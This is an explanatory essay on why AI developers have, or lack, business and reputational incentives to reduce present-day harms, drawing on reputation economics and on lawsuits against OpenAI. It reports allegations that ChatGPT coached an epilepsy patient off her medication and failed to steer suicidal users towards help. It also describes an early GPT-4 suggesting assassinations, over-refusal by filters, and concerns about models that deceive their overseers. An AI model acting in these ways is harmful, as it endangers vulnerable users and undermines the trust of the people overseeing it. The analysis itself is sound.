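# Commercial and reputational incentives for AI developers to reduce present-day harms

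## What developers gain and pay when they reduce harm

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have commercial and reputational incentives to reduce present-day harm, which is harm that an AI system already in use does to its users or to other people. A product that hurts people can drive customers away and bring lawsuits. A good record may give a developer more credibility with the public and governments when it speaks about risk and safety. Wide use also exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. Long-term risk, by contrast, is large-scale harm that people expect mainly from more capable systems, including loss of human control over them. Mitigation is anything a developer does to make present-day harm rarer or less severe. It costs money and sometimes drives customers away, so developers also have reasons not to do it.

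### One death and what it may cost

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023. By 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week on average, according to Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*, which relays a New York Times investigation. Amazon laid her off that November, and she needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States. She worried that her seizure medication, lamotrigine, slowed her thinking and speech.

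In January 2026 Wan asked ChatGPT about cutting her daily dose of epilepsy medication from 400 to 300 milligrams. ChatGPT called the idea reasonable and then produced schedules with even lower doses. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents' complaint describes a plan that reached zero in roughly 25 days without any doctor's approval. Wan became confused and lost track of time. She expressed worry about the lower doses at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to a medical professional, but in many chats, including some about alarming symptoms, it did not. She died in February of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

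For months, until her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, hardly anyone outside Wan's circle could have known what part a chatbot had played. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that the New York Times had reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. The Times report, Rosenbluth's *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything*, also ran in Singapore.

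OpenAI may have to pay damages, and it will pay lawyers whatever the verdict. It may also lose the trust of people who ask it medical questions, which would hurt the company. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and it launched a dedicated service for them in January 2026, the month Wan began cutting her dose. The parents' claims remain untested in court. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention. It had removed GPT-4o, the model Wan used, from its consumer app on 13 February, eight months before the parents sued, so their suit cannot have prompted the withdrawal. If nobody had recovered the messages, her death would probably have done the company very little harm.

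### Who bears the harm

How much a developer loses depends partly on its relation to the person hurt, since a paying customer can at least stop paying. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of news reports about AI incidents, mentions a 16-year-old with a paid ChatGPT subscription who sought information about suicide, ostensibly for a story, and later came to harm. The study does not name the teenager, but the case resembles that of Adam Raine, a Californian of the same age who died by suicide in 2025. According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, Raine started with homework questions and came to treat ChatGPT as a confidant. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The company denies responsibility and says that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and that he broke its terms of use.

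A user who doesn't pay has no subscription to cancel, though a developer may still value their attention and the chance of a later sale. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. For nearly three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework, cameras and hiking routes, according to his parents' account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). This suggests he was probably an unpaying user, since such light use rarely calls for a subscription. His parents allege that months of conversation about philosophy then reinforced troubling ideas about death, and that nobody alerted them after he asked about ending his life.

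Other victims never took part in the conversation. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports the allegation that ChatGPT had worsened his mental health crisis and failed to guide him towards professional help. The deaths led to separate lawsuits, a state case over Adams's killing and a federal case over Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). The same conversations can thus harm both a user and an identifiable third party. The harm to Adams could affect OpenAI through a court or through publicity, but not through her own choices as a customer.

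Harm to society at large is harder to document because no single person can point to a loss. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists harm to critical thinking among the many harms alleged. This is a weak example because it is only an allegation about a diffuse effect. An earlier case has firmer numbers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. The outlets could count their lost visitors, but the public had no such way to measure what it lost by having fewer independent sources of news.

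Incident records suggest that users do not bear most of the damage, though cases like Wan's may give the opposite impression. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found that most publicly reported incidents harmed people who were not deliberately interacting with the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) gives a more even split for the AI Incident Database, a public collection that covers AI of all kinds. In that database, 39% of incidents harmed members of the public going about ordinary civic life, 35% harmed users and 34% harmed vulnerable people, with overlaps between the groups. Both counts probably understate harm to users because they include only incidents that become public, and a harmful private conversation can stay hidden, while a deepfake usually has an audience.

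### Providers and deployers

A harmful system may involve more than one company. The provider makes the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act makes this distinction and doesn't count a person who uses a system privately as a deployer. In Wan's case, OpenAI was both provider and deployer, since it made GPT-4o and ran the app.

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on another company's model, and the assistant gives a customer ruinous advice. The customer complains to the bank. The complaint affects the provider only if the bank switches supplier, bargains for better terms or brings the provider into a lawsuit. Yet the bank may be unable to fix the problem itself, because it may have no way to retrain the model and, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, a provider can change a system without notifying its deployers.

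There is some evidence that deployers pay less attention to such risks. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. Companies that had provided the system had named the relevant type of risk in earlier filings in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed it. Filings are an imperfect guide to what a company's engineers worry about, because they record what the company tells investors.

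### What mitigation costs

Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract companies' and authorities' responses from 9,705 news articles on AI incidents, and found some response in 6,893 of them. They sorted the responses using a list of mitigations that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compiled from published frameworks. About 40% of the labels they assigned were for categories missing from the original list, including product withdrawals, court action, compensation and flat denial. Denial may protect a company from liability, but it doesn't make harm less common, so it is not a mitigation in the sense used here. News articles also report the measures companies announced, but those measures may not have worked, and the articles seldom say how much they cost. The costs have to be estimated largely from how each measure operates.

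Developers can change the model itself through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. The developer pays for the raters and the computing. Some researchers argue that the method hides bad behaviour without removing it, in which case the model is less safe than the developer thinks.

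Testing before release takes skilled staff and, above all, time. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its failures, can uncover rare and serious faults, but it is expensive and can miss whole classes of risk. Testing also delays the product's release. The Raine family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market, and that the decision had raised the company's valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars. He was arguing against OpenAI, but if his claim is even roughly right, delay can cost a developer far more than the testers' wages.

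Retrieval reduces invented facts by having the system look up documents in a trusted source and base its answer on them. It also makes the system more complex and slower to answer, and the answers are only as reliable as the source.

Filters and monitoring catch some of the harms that training doesn't prevent. A filter checks a user's request or a model's answer before it is sent, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Monitoring looks for warning signs in how people use the model and may pass them to a person. Both use computing power for every message they check, and human review can take a large workforce. In one example from Popchanovska and colleagues' data, YouTube had to clear disturbing videos from its children's app and said that thousands of people would be flagging content around the clock.

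Filters also refuse legitimate requests, which hurts users first. Wan's parents argue that OpenAI should have made advice on prescription drugs a hard limit. They point to its published rules for model behaviour, under which no user can override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. OpenAI therefore had a firmer kind of rule available. But people may lose much more when a chatbot declines to explain a side effect than when it declines to recite a novel. If a filter wrongly turned away one in a hundred of the 300 million people who ask about health each week, it would fail three million of them. A ban on dosing plans alone would block far fewer useful answers than a ban on medical topics, so the harm to users depends largely on how precisely a developer can define what to refuse.

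Age checks let a developer apply stricter rules to children, but they add a step at sign-up, may require personal data, and misclassify some adults as minors. After the Raine suit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but it relaxed restrictions related to mental health a month later, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The timing fits two explanations: the company may have found the restrictions too burdensome, or it may have found a way to target them better.

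Some mitigations work by making people use the product less. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how grave their son's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length before his safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company already had technology to block copyrighted material and chose not to use it for self-harm. OpenAI disputes its responsibility, but the conflict between safety and engagement exists whatever the verdict. A chatbot that had firmly sent Wan back to her neurologist would very likely have received fewer messages from her, and that success would have appeared as a decline in weekly use.

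Withdrawing a product is the bluntest measure. The developer gives up the product's revenue and disappoints the people who liked it. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023.

### How harm returns to the developer

Against these costs stand the losses that mitigation can prevent, which reach a developer through several channels:

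- Users may leave, or trust the product with less, when they hear that it has hurt someone.
- Business buyers may choose another provider or demand safeguards before they sign.
- Investors may withhold money or ask for a higher return if they expect harm to become a loss; Allmendinger and colleagues cite a count in which 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2025 (one that a reasonable investor would consider important), up from 12% in 2023.
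- Staff may resign, decline to join or take what they know to the public, and the attorneys general draw on whistleblowers in their suits against OpenAI.
- Courts and regulators may impose damages, fines or changes to a product, and with Florida, which sued in June 2026, similar claims against OpenAI now await nine state courts.
- Insurers may raise their premiums or exclude AI from their cover, which leaves the developer to carry the loss.

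A firm's reputational penalty is the profit it loses, apart from fines and damages, because customers, investors or staff trust it less. Economists use models of reputation to try to predict when this penalty is large enough to change how a firm behaves.

Developers have an incentive to reduce harm if doing so prevents losses or brings gains to their business, but knowing that this incentive exists reveals little about how much spending it justifies. For example, if a fault will cost a developer $2 million and its victims $50 million, the developer has a real incentive to fix it, but on commercial grounds alone it will spend no more than $2 million.

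One view of these incentives is that reducing harm is profitable, because customers buy and keep using products they trust. A second view is that this work also prepares developers for long-term risks. It earns them credibility, and iterative deployment, the release of systems in steps with corrections along the way, teaches them lessons they will need for more capable systems. Critics reply that the incentives leave out externalities, the costs of a firm's activity that fall on people outside its transactions, so a developer can look after its customers and still harm people who cannot make it pay for the damage.

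## The view that reducing harm pays

The business case for mitigation starts from the fact that buyers cannot fully test a model's safety. A person who tries a chatbot for an afternoon can judge whether it writes well, but not how it will answer someone who, like Bowen Wan, has spent weeks cutting down her epilepsy medication and has begun to lose track of time. Even a company with its own testers sees only a small sample of what a model will do. Buyers therefore rely largely on the developer's record, and a developer with a good record can charge more than an unknown one, or keep customers who would otherwise leave. A developer that skimps on safety saves money now but may lose that extra profit for years.

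### What a good name is worth

Economists worked out this argument for ordinary goods in the early 1980s. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises and its managers placed no value on honesty for its own sake. They assumed that customers freely tell each other everything, so a seller that cheats one customer loses all of them.

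Even that does not keep the seller honest if competition has pushed the price of a high-quality product down to what it costs to make. An honest seller then earns nothing beyond its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It does better to make the cheapest version, sell it at the high-quality price for one period and leave the market. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot check, so nobody supplies it. Klein and Leffler conclude that the price must stay far enough above the costs a firm could recover by closing down that the future profit it would lose by cheating outweighs the one-off gain. They liken the extra that buyers pay to "protection money".

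Such profits attract competitors, but newcomers cannot win customers by cutting the price, because buyers take a low price as a sign of low quality. Firms instead compete by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as an expensive sign bearing the firm's name, and this spending works like collateral. A data centre is poor collateral for an AI developer, which can rent it to somebody else, but money spent on making a product's name familiar is lost once people distrust the name.

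Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied the same temptation to cut quality and take a quick profit before buyers notice. The working paper behind that article, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, has a simple formula for the price that removes the temptation. Let c(q) be the cost of making a product of quality q, c(q₀) the cost of the lowest quality on the market, and r the interest rate per period. The price is then

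p(q) = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

Buyers pay the cost of the product plus interest on the amount the seller could save by cutting quality to the minimum. If a safe product costs 30 a year to supply, the worst one costs 20 and the interest rate is 10%, the price must be 31. A seller that keeps up its quality earns 1 every year, while one that cuts quality earns 11 once and then nothing. At 10% interest, the two are worth the same.

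A new firm has no record, so it has to sell its first good products at the price of bad ones. In the example, it spends 30 and receives 20, and the later margin of 1 a year is a 10% return on that loss of 10. In this sense, a developer's reputation is an asset it has bought, and a scandal can destroy it.

### The condition for a one-year lapse

These models assume that buyers always find out what they bought. Buyers of AI often may not, so a more realistic condition for when reducing harm pays has to allow for harm that stays hidden and for customers who forgive the harm they discover.

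Imagine a developer that considers skipping a mitigation for one year, which would save it C. With probability d, somebody discovers the resulting harm and attributes it to the developer, which then loses a share s of its future profit. Let M be its yearly margin and r the rate at which it discounts the future. A sum of M/r invested at the rate r would yield M every year, so a lasting profit of M a year is worth M/r today. The expected loss from the lapse is d × s × M/r, and mitigation pays if

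d × s × M/r ≥ C

If discovery is certain and every customer leaves, d and s both equal 1 and the condition becomes M ≥ r × C, which is Shapiro's result.

If C = 10, M = 40 and r = 0.10, with money in millions of dollars, the developer's future profit is worth 400, so mitigation pays if d × s is at least 10/400, or 2.5%. A one-in-ten chance of discovery is enough if the developer would then lose a quarter of its business. This is the strongest form of the business case because it can hold even if managers don't care about the victims and think it very likely that nobody will ever find out.

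Growth strengthens the case further. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest because it has more to lose. If the margin in the example grows by 5% a year, future profit is worth 40/(0.10 − 0.05) = 800, and d × s need only reach 1.25%.

The weak point is d, which depends on somebody noticing the harm and then connecting it with the right company. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, a bad one reduces sales across the whole industry, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. A provider whose model runs inside a bank's customer assistant is in roughly this position. Wan's death shows how a harm can go unnoticed, since d would have been close to zero without her recovered messages.

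Shapiro's 1980 paper gives safety features as an example of something buyers may struggle to judge even after buying the product. In his model, a one-in-ten chance of detection in each period raises the premium needed to keep a seller honest as much as a tenfold rise in the interest rate would. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation is an imperfect incentive because it rewards good quality only after a delay. When sellers must choose their quality permanently, they choose a lower level than they would if buyers could see it.

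### Races and short horizons

If r is 0.50 and nothing else changes, the same future profit is worth only 80, and d × s must reach 12.5% for mitigation to pay, five times as much as before. Mitigation no longer pays if the chance of discovery is one in ten, because even if every customer left for good, the expected loss would be 8, which is less than the saving of 10.

The discount rate in this condition also includes doubt about whether the company has a future to protect, so it can reach 50% even though hardly any large company has to pay that much interest. Suppose a developer discounts money at an ordinary 10% and sees a 27% chance each year that a rival will permanently wipe out its margin. Its future profit is then also worth about 80. A race or a shortage of cash can create this kind of doubt. For example, the managers of a start-up that must raise money within months have little reason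 to worry about its reputation in five years.

Managers can be more impatient for results than shareholders are. Their pay and job security depend partly on recent results, and *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) argues that even well-designed pay schemes can produce some bias towards the short term. A product manager whose bonus depends on this year's user numbers may therefore skip a mitigation that shareholders would want if they knew about it.

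A race also raises C, because the cost of a safety test that delays a release includes the customers who sign up with a rival in the meantime. At C = 30 and r = 0.50, d × s would have to reach 37.5%. Slow discovery also raises the threshold more when a developer is impatient. If the harm comes to light two years later than in the basic example, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 3% at a 10% discount rate, but from 12.5% to about 28% at a 50% rate.

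Klein and Leffler describe an extreme version of the short horizon. If everyone knows when a firm will stop trading, it has no reason to be honest in its last period, and buyers will not pay for quality then. The same reasoning applies to the period before that, and so on back to the start, so no premium can keep the firm honest. A premium can still work if nobody knows the date. Retiring one model does not create this problem for a developer that will sell the next one under the same name. A developer comes closer to the problem if its managers believe that whoever first builds a far more capable system will take the entire market, because they then expect that event to settle who gets all later sales.

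The premium can also fail to deter cheating if cheating lets a firm increase its output enough. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at a real interest rate of 5%, the increase would have to be more than 20 times. At 50%, the same formula gives a limit of only two times. A popular chatbot might be able to triple its output before customers noticed a fault, which would be hard for a factory.

Competition has opposite effects on the condition. It raises s by giving unhappy customers somewhere to go, but it also lowers M. If rivals drove the margin in the first example down from 40 to 4, d × s would have to reach 25% even at a 10% discount rate. A monopolist has the large margin, but its customers have nowhere else to go. Reputation therefore disciplines a developer best when the developer has both a good profit and credible rivals, which is a hard combination to sustain.

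### Gains that do not depend on discovery

The calculation so far counts only the losses that mitigation prevents. Supporters of the business case claim that mitigation also brings benefits whether or not anyone would have discovered the harm. If these benefits are worth B, the developer has to recover only C − B of the cost through its reputation. With C = 10 and B = 4, the threshold falls from 2.5% to 1.5% at a 10% discount rate, and from 12.5% to 7.5% at a 50% rate. If B is at least as large as C, mitigation pays for itself without any effect on the developer's reputation.

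The most important of these benefits is a better product. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. An aligned system is usually both more helpful and less dangerous, and the same techniques often achieve both. Guest and colleagues infer that developers already have strong reasons to fund this work, and advise governments and charities to fund safety research that does less for the product. The standard example of a technique with both benefits is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). It also made chatbots better at answering questions.

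Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways of using human feedback. Delaney and colleagues found no papers specifically on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, and expected little increase in the companies' incentive to study those risks. This fits the idea that developers prefer safety research that improves what they sell, but doesn't prove it, because researchers may have thought human feedback was the most promising approach. The count also leaves out unpublished work, and it covers research on large-scale accidents and misuse, so it is only indirect evidence about present-day harm.

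However, helpfulness and safety can conflict. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only then trained it to be harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester of the early version, which nobody claims OpenAI meant to release. The tester pretended to be a radical opposed to AI, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, by name. The first round of training had made the model more useful to almost everyone, including people who wanted to do harm, and the second made it less useful to those people, who might have been paying customers. The claim that safer models are better products therefore holds for invented facts and misunderstood instructions, but it is much weaker for misuse, where the person harmed is usually someone other than the user.

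Partial safety improvements carry a risk that Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". A system may become safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, even though the public would be better off without it.

Businesses that buy AI are probably stricter than individual users. A hospital group or an insurer can run its own tests before it signs and keep records of failures afterwards, which raises d. It also buys enough that losing it would hurt the developer, which raises s. It could write safety terms into the contract, but it may not need to go to court to enforce them. Klein and Leffler cite research, which they admit is sketchy, suggesting that companies hold each other to their promises mainly by threatening to take their business elsewhere. But a business wants a system that is reliable for its own purposes. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications will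 complain if the software crashes, but it may never learn that the software rejected good candidates, because those candidates went to work somewhere else.

Good conduct may also help a developer recruit. Delaney and colleagues expect companies with a better reputation for safety to find it easier to attract talented people as well as customers, and Bénabou and Tirole make a similar point about motivated employees in general. This matters more in AI than in most industries, since a few hundred researchers can make a large difference to a company's products and rivals are eager to hire them. Staff are also better placed than customers to know whether the company's safety work is real. If the company skipped a test, for example, the people who would have run it would probably know.

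Developers may also reduce harm in the hope of avoiding harsh regulation. Bénabou and Tirole treat placating regulators as a way for a firm to strengthen its market position, and warn that its effect on public welfare is far more ambiguous than that of taking a longer view. Everyone may gain if a developer's good conduct prevents a clumsy rule, but the public loses if the developer does just enough to prevent a rule that would have reduced harm further. The incentive is also weakened because regulation usually applies to the whole industry. A careful developer shares the benefit of its good conduct with careless rivals, and one careless rival can still bring about the rule.

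A trusted developer may have reasons to want regulation. Bénabou and Tirole observe that a firm can encourage safety rules that burden its competitors more than itself. Shapiro's 1980 paper gives a reason to oppose regulation. When the law raises the minimum quality, buyers have less to fear from an unknown seller, so a good reputation loses some of its value. This is mostly good for the public, because a legal minimum also makes it easier for reputation to deter lapses. If the law already enforced half of the mitigation in the first example, a lapse could save the developer only 5, and d × s would need to reach only 1.25%.

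### The race to the top

Developers make a version of this case themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it wants to start a "race to the top" in which AI developers have to compete to offer the safest systems. The idea is that if a careful developer wins customers and staff because it is careful, its rivals will have to copy it or lose business.

The lapse condition shows how this could work. When a safer alternative is on sale, customers who hear about a harmful incident can switch to it, so s rises for every developer that has fallen behind. When one company publishes safety test results, buyers can ask the others why they haven't published theirs.

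But a leader that succeeds in this way loses some of its advantage once everyone has matched its safety. In Bénabou and Tirole's analysis of good deeds, as more people take part, those who do so earn less honour and those who stay out suffer more stigma. If the same holds for companies, a race to the top would begin with rewards for the leader, and any further progress would come from penalties for the stragglers. The race would also favour the kinds of safety that outsiders can compare, because it is easier to compete on a published test score than on the quality of a private review.

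Anthropic's phrase describes a strategy but is not evidence that the strategy works, and the company stands to gain if people believe it. Doubting the argument does not mean that the company's executives are insincere. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI when they began. They still left the companies' values out of their analysis, partly because the companies may become more driven by profit as the sums at stake grow.

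### What a manager may spend

A manager who pays for mitigation is usually spending the shareholders' money. People have long disagreed about how much corporate responsibility requires or allows the manager to spend. The fault described in the previous section would cost the developer $2 million and the victims $50 million. Suppose that repairing it would cost $3 million and that no law requires the repair.

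*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) gives the strictest answer. A manager works for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. If he spends more on a public goal than the law or the firm's own interest requires, for example to cut pollution further, he is in effect taxing the owners, customers or staff and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do so. Friedman also doubts that a manager would know how to spend the money well, and adds that the shareholders might fire him and his customers might go to less scrupulous competitors. On this reasoning, the developer should not make the repair, because it would spend $3 million to save itself $2 million.

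Friedman's doctrine is less permissive towards companies than its reputation suggests. He insisted on competition "without deception or fraud", so the developer could hardly sell the product as safe while keeping quiet about the fault. If it told its customers, more of them might leave, and the loss could grow well beyond $2 million. Friedman also accepted spending that serves the firm in the long run. His example was a major employer in a small town that pays for local amenities because they help it attract good staff. He thought it hypocritical to call such spending social responsibility, but he was not very indignant about it.

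He also allowed owners to choose a different aim. People might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and its manager should then pursue that purpose. This leaves room for a company such as Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors are legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. If the owners really want the developer to protect outsiders at some cost to profit, a manager who repairs the fault is following their instructions.

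Jensen (2002) identified a similar limit in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, which argues against stakeholder theory, the view that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company. He objected that managers who pursue many goals at once have no principled way to trade one against another. A system for rating their performance may contain two dozen measures and still give no overall score. A developer's safety team can easily run into this problem. Suppose a new filter reduces dangerous answers by a fifth but doubles the number of harmless questions that the model refuses. Separate measures of these effects don't determine whether the team should keep the filter.

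Jensen would settle it by asking which choice adds more to the firm's long-run value. Under his "enlightened value maximization", managers attend closely to customers, staff and others, but judge every trade-off by that one measure. The manager in the example could therefore spend up to the developer's full long-run loss on the repair. If the $2 million covered only damages and this year's cancellations, and the fault would also drive away staff and future customers worth another $1.5 million, the repair would pay. The victims' $50 million would still count only to the extent that it led to losses for the company.

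Bénabou and Tirole distinguish three motives companies might have for doing more than this. The first is to correct managers' short-term bias. One of their examples is skimping on safety, which raises profit today but leads to lawsuits and boycotts later. Responsible conduct of this kind makes shareholders richer, and the spending limit is the same as Jensen's. Managers can therefore ignore a real incentive. A developer that fails to make a profitable repair has made a mistake, at least from its owners' point of view, and its failure doesn't refute the business case.

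The second motive comes from customers, investors and employees who will give up some money so that the company behaves better. Bénabou and Tirole call this delegated philanthropy, and one of their examples is Starbucks, which attracts customers by buying fair-trade coffee. Delegation makes particular sense when the good deed is to avoid harming someone. A person who worries about dangerous chatbots can give money to charity, but only the developer can repair a fault in its model. If customers who cared about the victims would pay $700,000 more in total, and staff would accept $500,000 less, the developer could spend up to $3.2 million without reducing its profit, so the repair would go ahead. This is the only version of the business case in which outsiders' losses matter in themselves, though only as much as other people are willing to pay.

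In the third case, executives or directors spend the company's money on causes they favour. They could pay for the $3 million repair, or a $30 million one, but the shareholders would bear the expense. Bénabou and Tirole point out that managers can do this on a large scale only if investors cannot easily remove them, and that such spending makes the company less attractive to new investors. Founders who keep control of their company have more freedom to do this than hired managers. But developers that need to raise billions of dollars for computing power cannot risk losing many investors.

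The three motives are hard to tell apart from outside. A company may appoint a head of safety to prevent expensive mistakes, to satisfy its customers or because its founder worries about the risks, and the appointment would look much the same in each case. Profit figures do not help much either. Bénabou and Tirole report that studies across many industries found either no correlation or a slightly positive one between responsible conduct and company returns. Even a positive correlation could mean that profitable companies can better afford to behave well. And if responsible conduct pays mainly because it prevents rare disasters, researchers need a very large sample of companies to see the benefit, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

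## The view that present-day work prepares developers for long-term risks

Fixing a present-day harm may be worthwhile even when it costs a developer more than it saves, if the work also helps the developer prepare for long-term risks. People who hold this view make three independent claims. The first is that handling present-day harms well makes a developer more credible when it later warns of greater dangers. The second is that real use reveals failures that tests miss. The third is that the teams, tools and habits a developer builds now will still be useful when its systems are far more capable.

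### Credibility for later warnings

A developer may one day find evidence that AI is becoming too dangerous to build, and need governments to act on it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) includes this possibility among three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, making it safe is achievable but takes a major scientific effort. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, and Anthropic's job would be to show that safety techniques do not work and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building such systems.

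A developer's warning that its model is dangerous would be useless if nobody believed it. A company would struggle to persuade a government that a model no outsider had seen was dangerous if it had spent years denying that its chatbot hurt teenagers. The government might take the warning more seriously if the company had admitted its faults and fixed them.

For this to work, people have to notice the good conduct, which is hard because a prevented harm leaves no trace. They also have to trust the developer on a different subject, although a developer that gives sound medical information may be a poor judge of whether people could lose control of a model. Finally, the developer has to give the warning even if it hurts sales. Listeners may suspect that the warning is meant to increase sales, because calling a product too powerful to release also advertises it.

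In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, citing the danger of misuse, but gave some news outlets a demonstration. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), many academic researchers called the warning overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model months later.

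In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented the GPT-2 episode as an example of outsized caution. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2, objected that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned, and that many security experts had thanked it. He feared that the new account would make people treat concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. An early warning can therefore damage a developer's credibility if the danger does not appear, even when the caution was reasonable at the time.

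In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who then led a safety research group at Anthropic, lists what a developer must achieve as AI approaches and passes human abilities. Some of these goals bear on the argument, though he doesn't make a case for reducing present-day harm. He warns that a company does itself great harm and threatens its credibility if its safety rules are so strict that they trigger a clearly unwarranted pause. He also wants developers to turn early signs of danger into simple, rigorous demonstrations that a less technical audience can follow. People who can see the danger have less need to trust the developer, so such demonstrations could partly substitute for a good track record.

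### Failures that tests miss

Testers can try only a small share of what users will do. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has roughly a 10% chance of finding it, but a service with 10 million conversations a day will produce about ten cases daily. Users also ask for things that no tester imagined.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) bases its case for iterative deployment on these limits. OpenAI said that it released systems gradually to more people and ran them on its own service, where it could watch for misuse and respond. It also learned from use, taking ChatGPT answers that people had flagged as incorrect as a main source of data for its work on accuracy. It reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, but this is OpenAI's own figure and does not separate the effect of the feedback from other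 differences between the models. The company also argued that society needs time to adjust, and that people can discuss AI better once they have used it.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI connects this practice to long-term risks. It wrote that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little from today's systems about the dangerous one, and could at best practice by treating weak models as if they were powerful. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which helps developers make the next one safe. It wrote that, under this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

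This requires successive systems to be similar enough for lessons to still apply, and serious failures to appear first in a mild form. The developer also has to notice the failures and correct them before the next release. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would change so little between releases. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, are useful but not definitive.

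A stronger reason for doubt, given in Anthropic's essay, is that some problems may arise only once a system can understand its situation and deceive people. The essay also says that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, a developer could release many models without a disaster and still know little about the risks of the next one.

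Developers can also learn these lessons through serious harm to users. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, told Nolan that gradual release may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". If Bowen Wan's parents are right about the part ChatGPT played in her death, OpenAI could learn from her full conversations only after she had died.

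A developer can learn from use without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model that could work on its own for long periods. The trial exposed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It also added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something its staff would never have approved. It then restored limited access. OpenAI counts this as evidence for iterative deployment. The trial supports the claim that use reveals what tests miss, but it is much weaker evidence for wide commercial release, since the users were the company's own staff.

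### Teams, tools and habits

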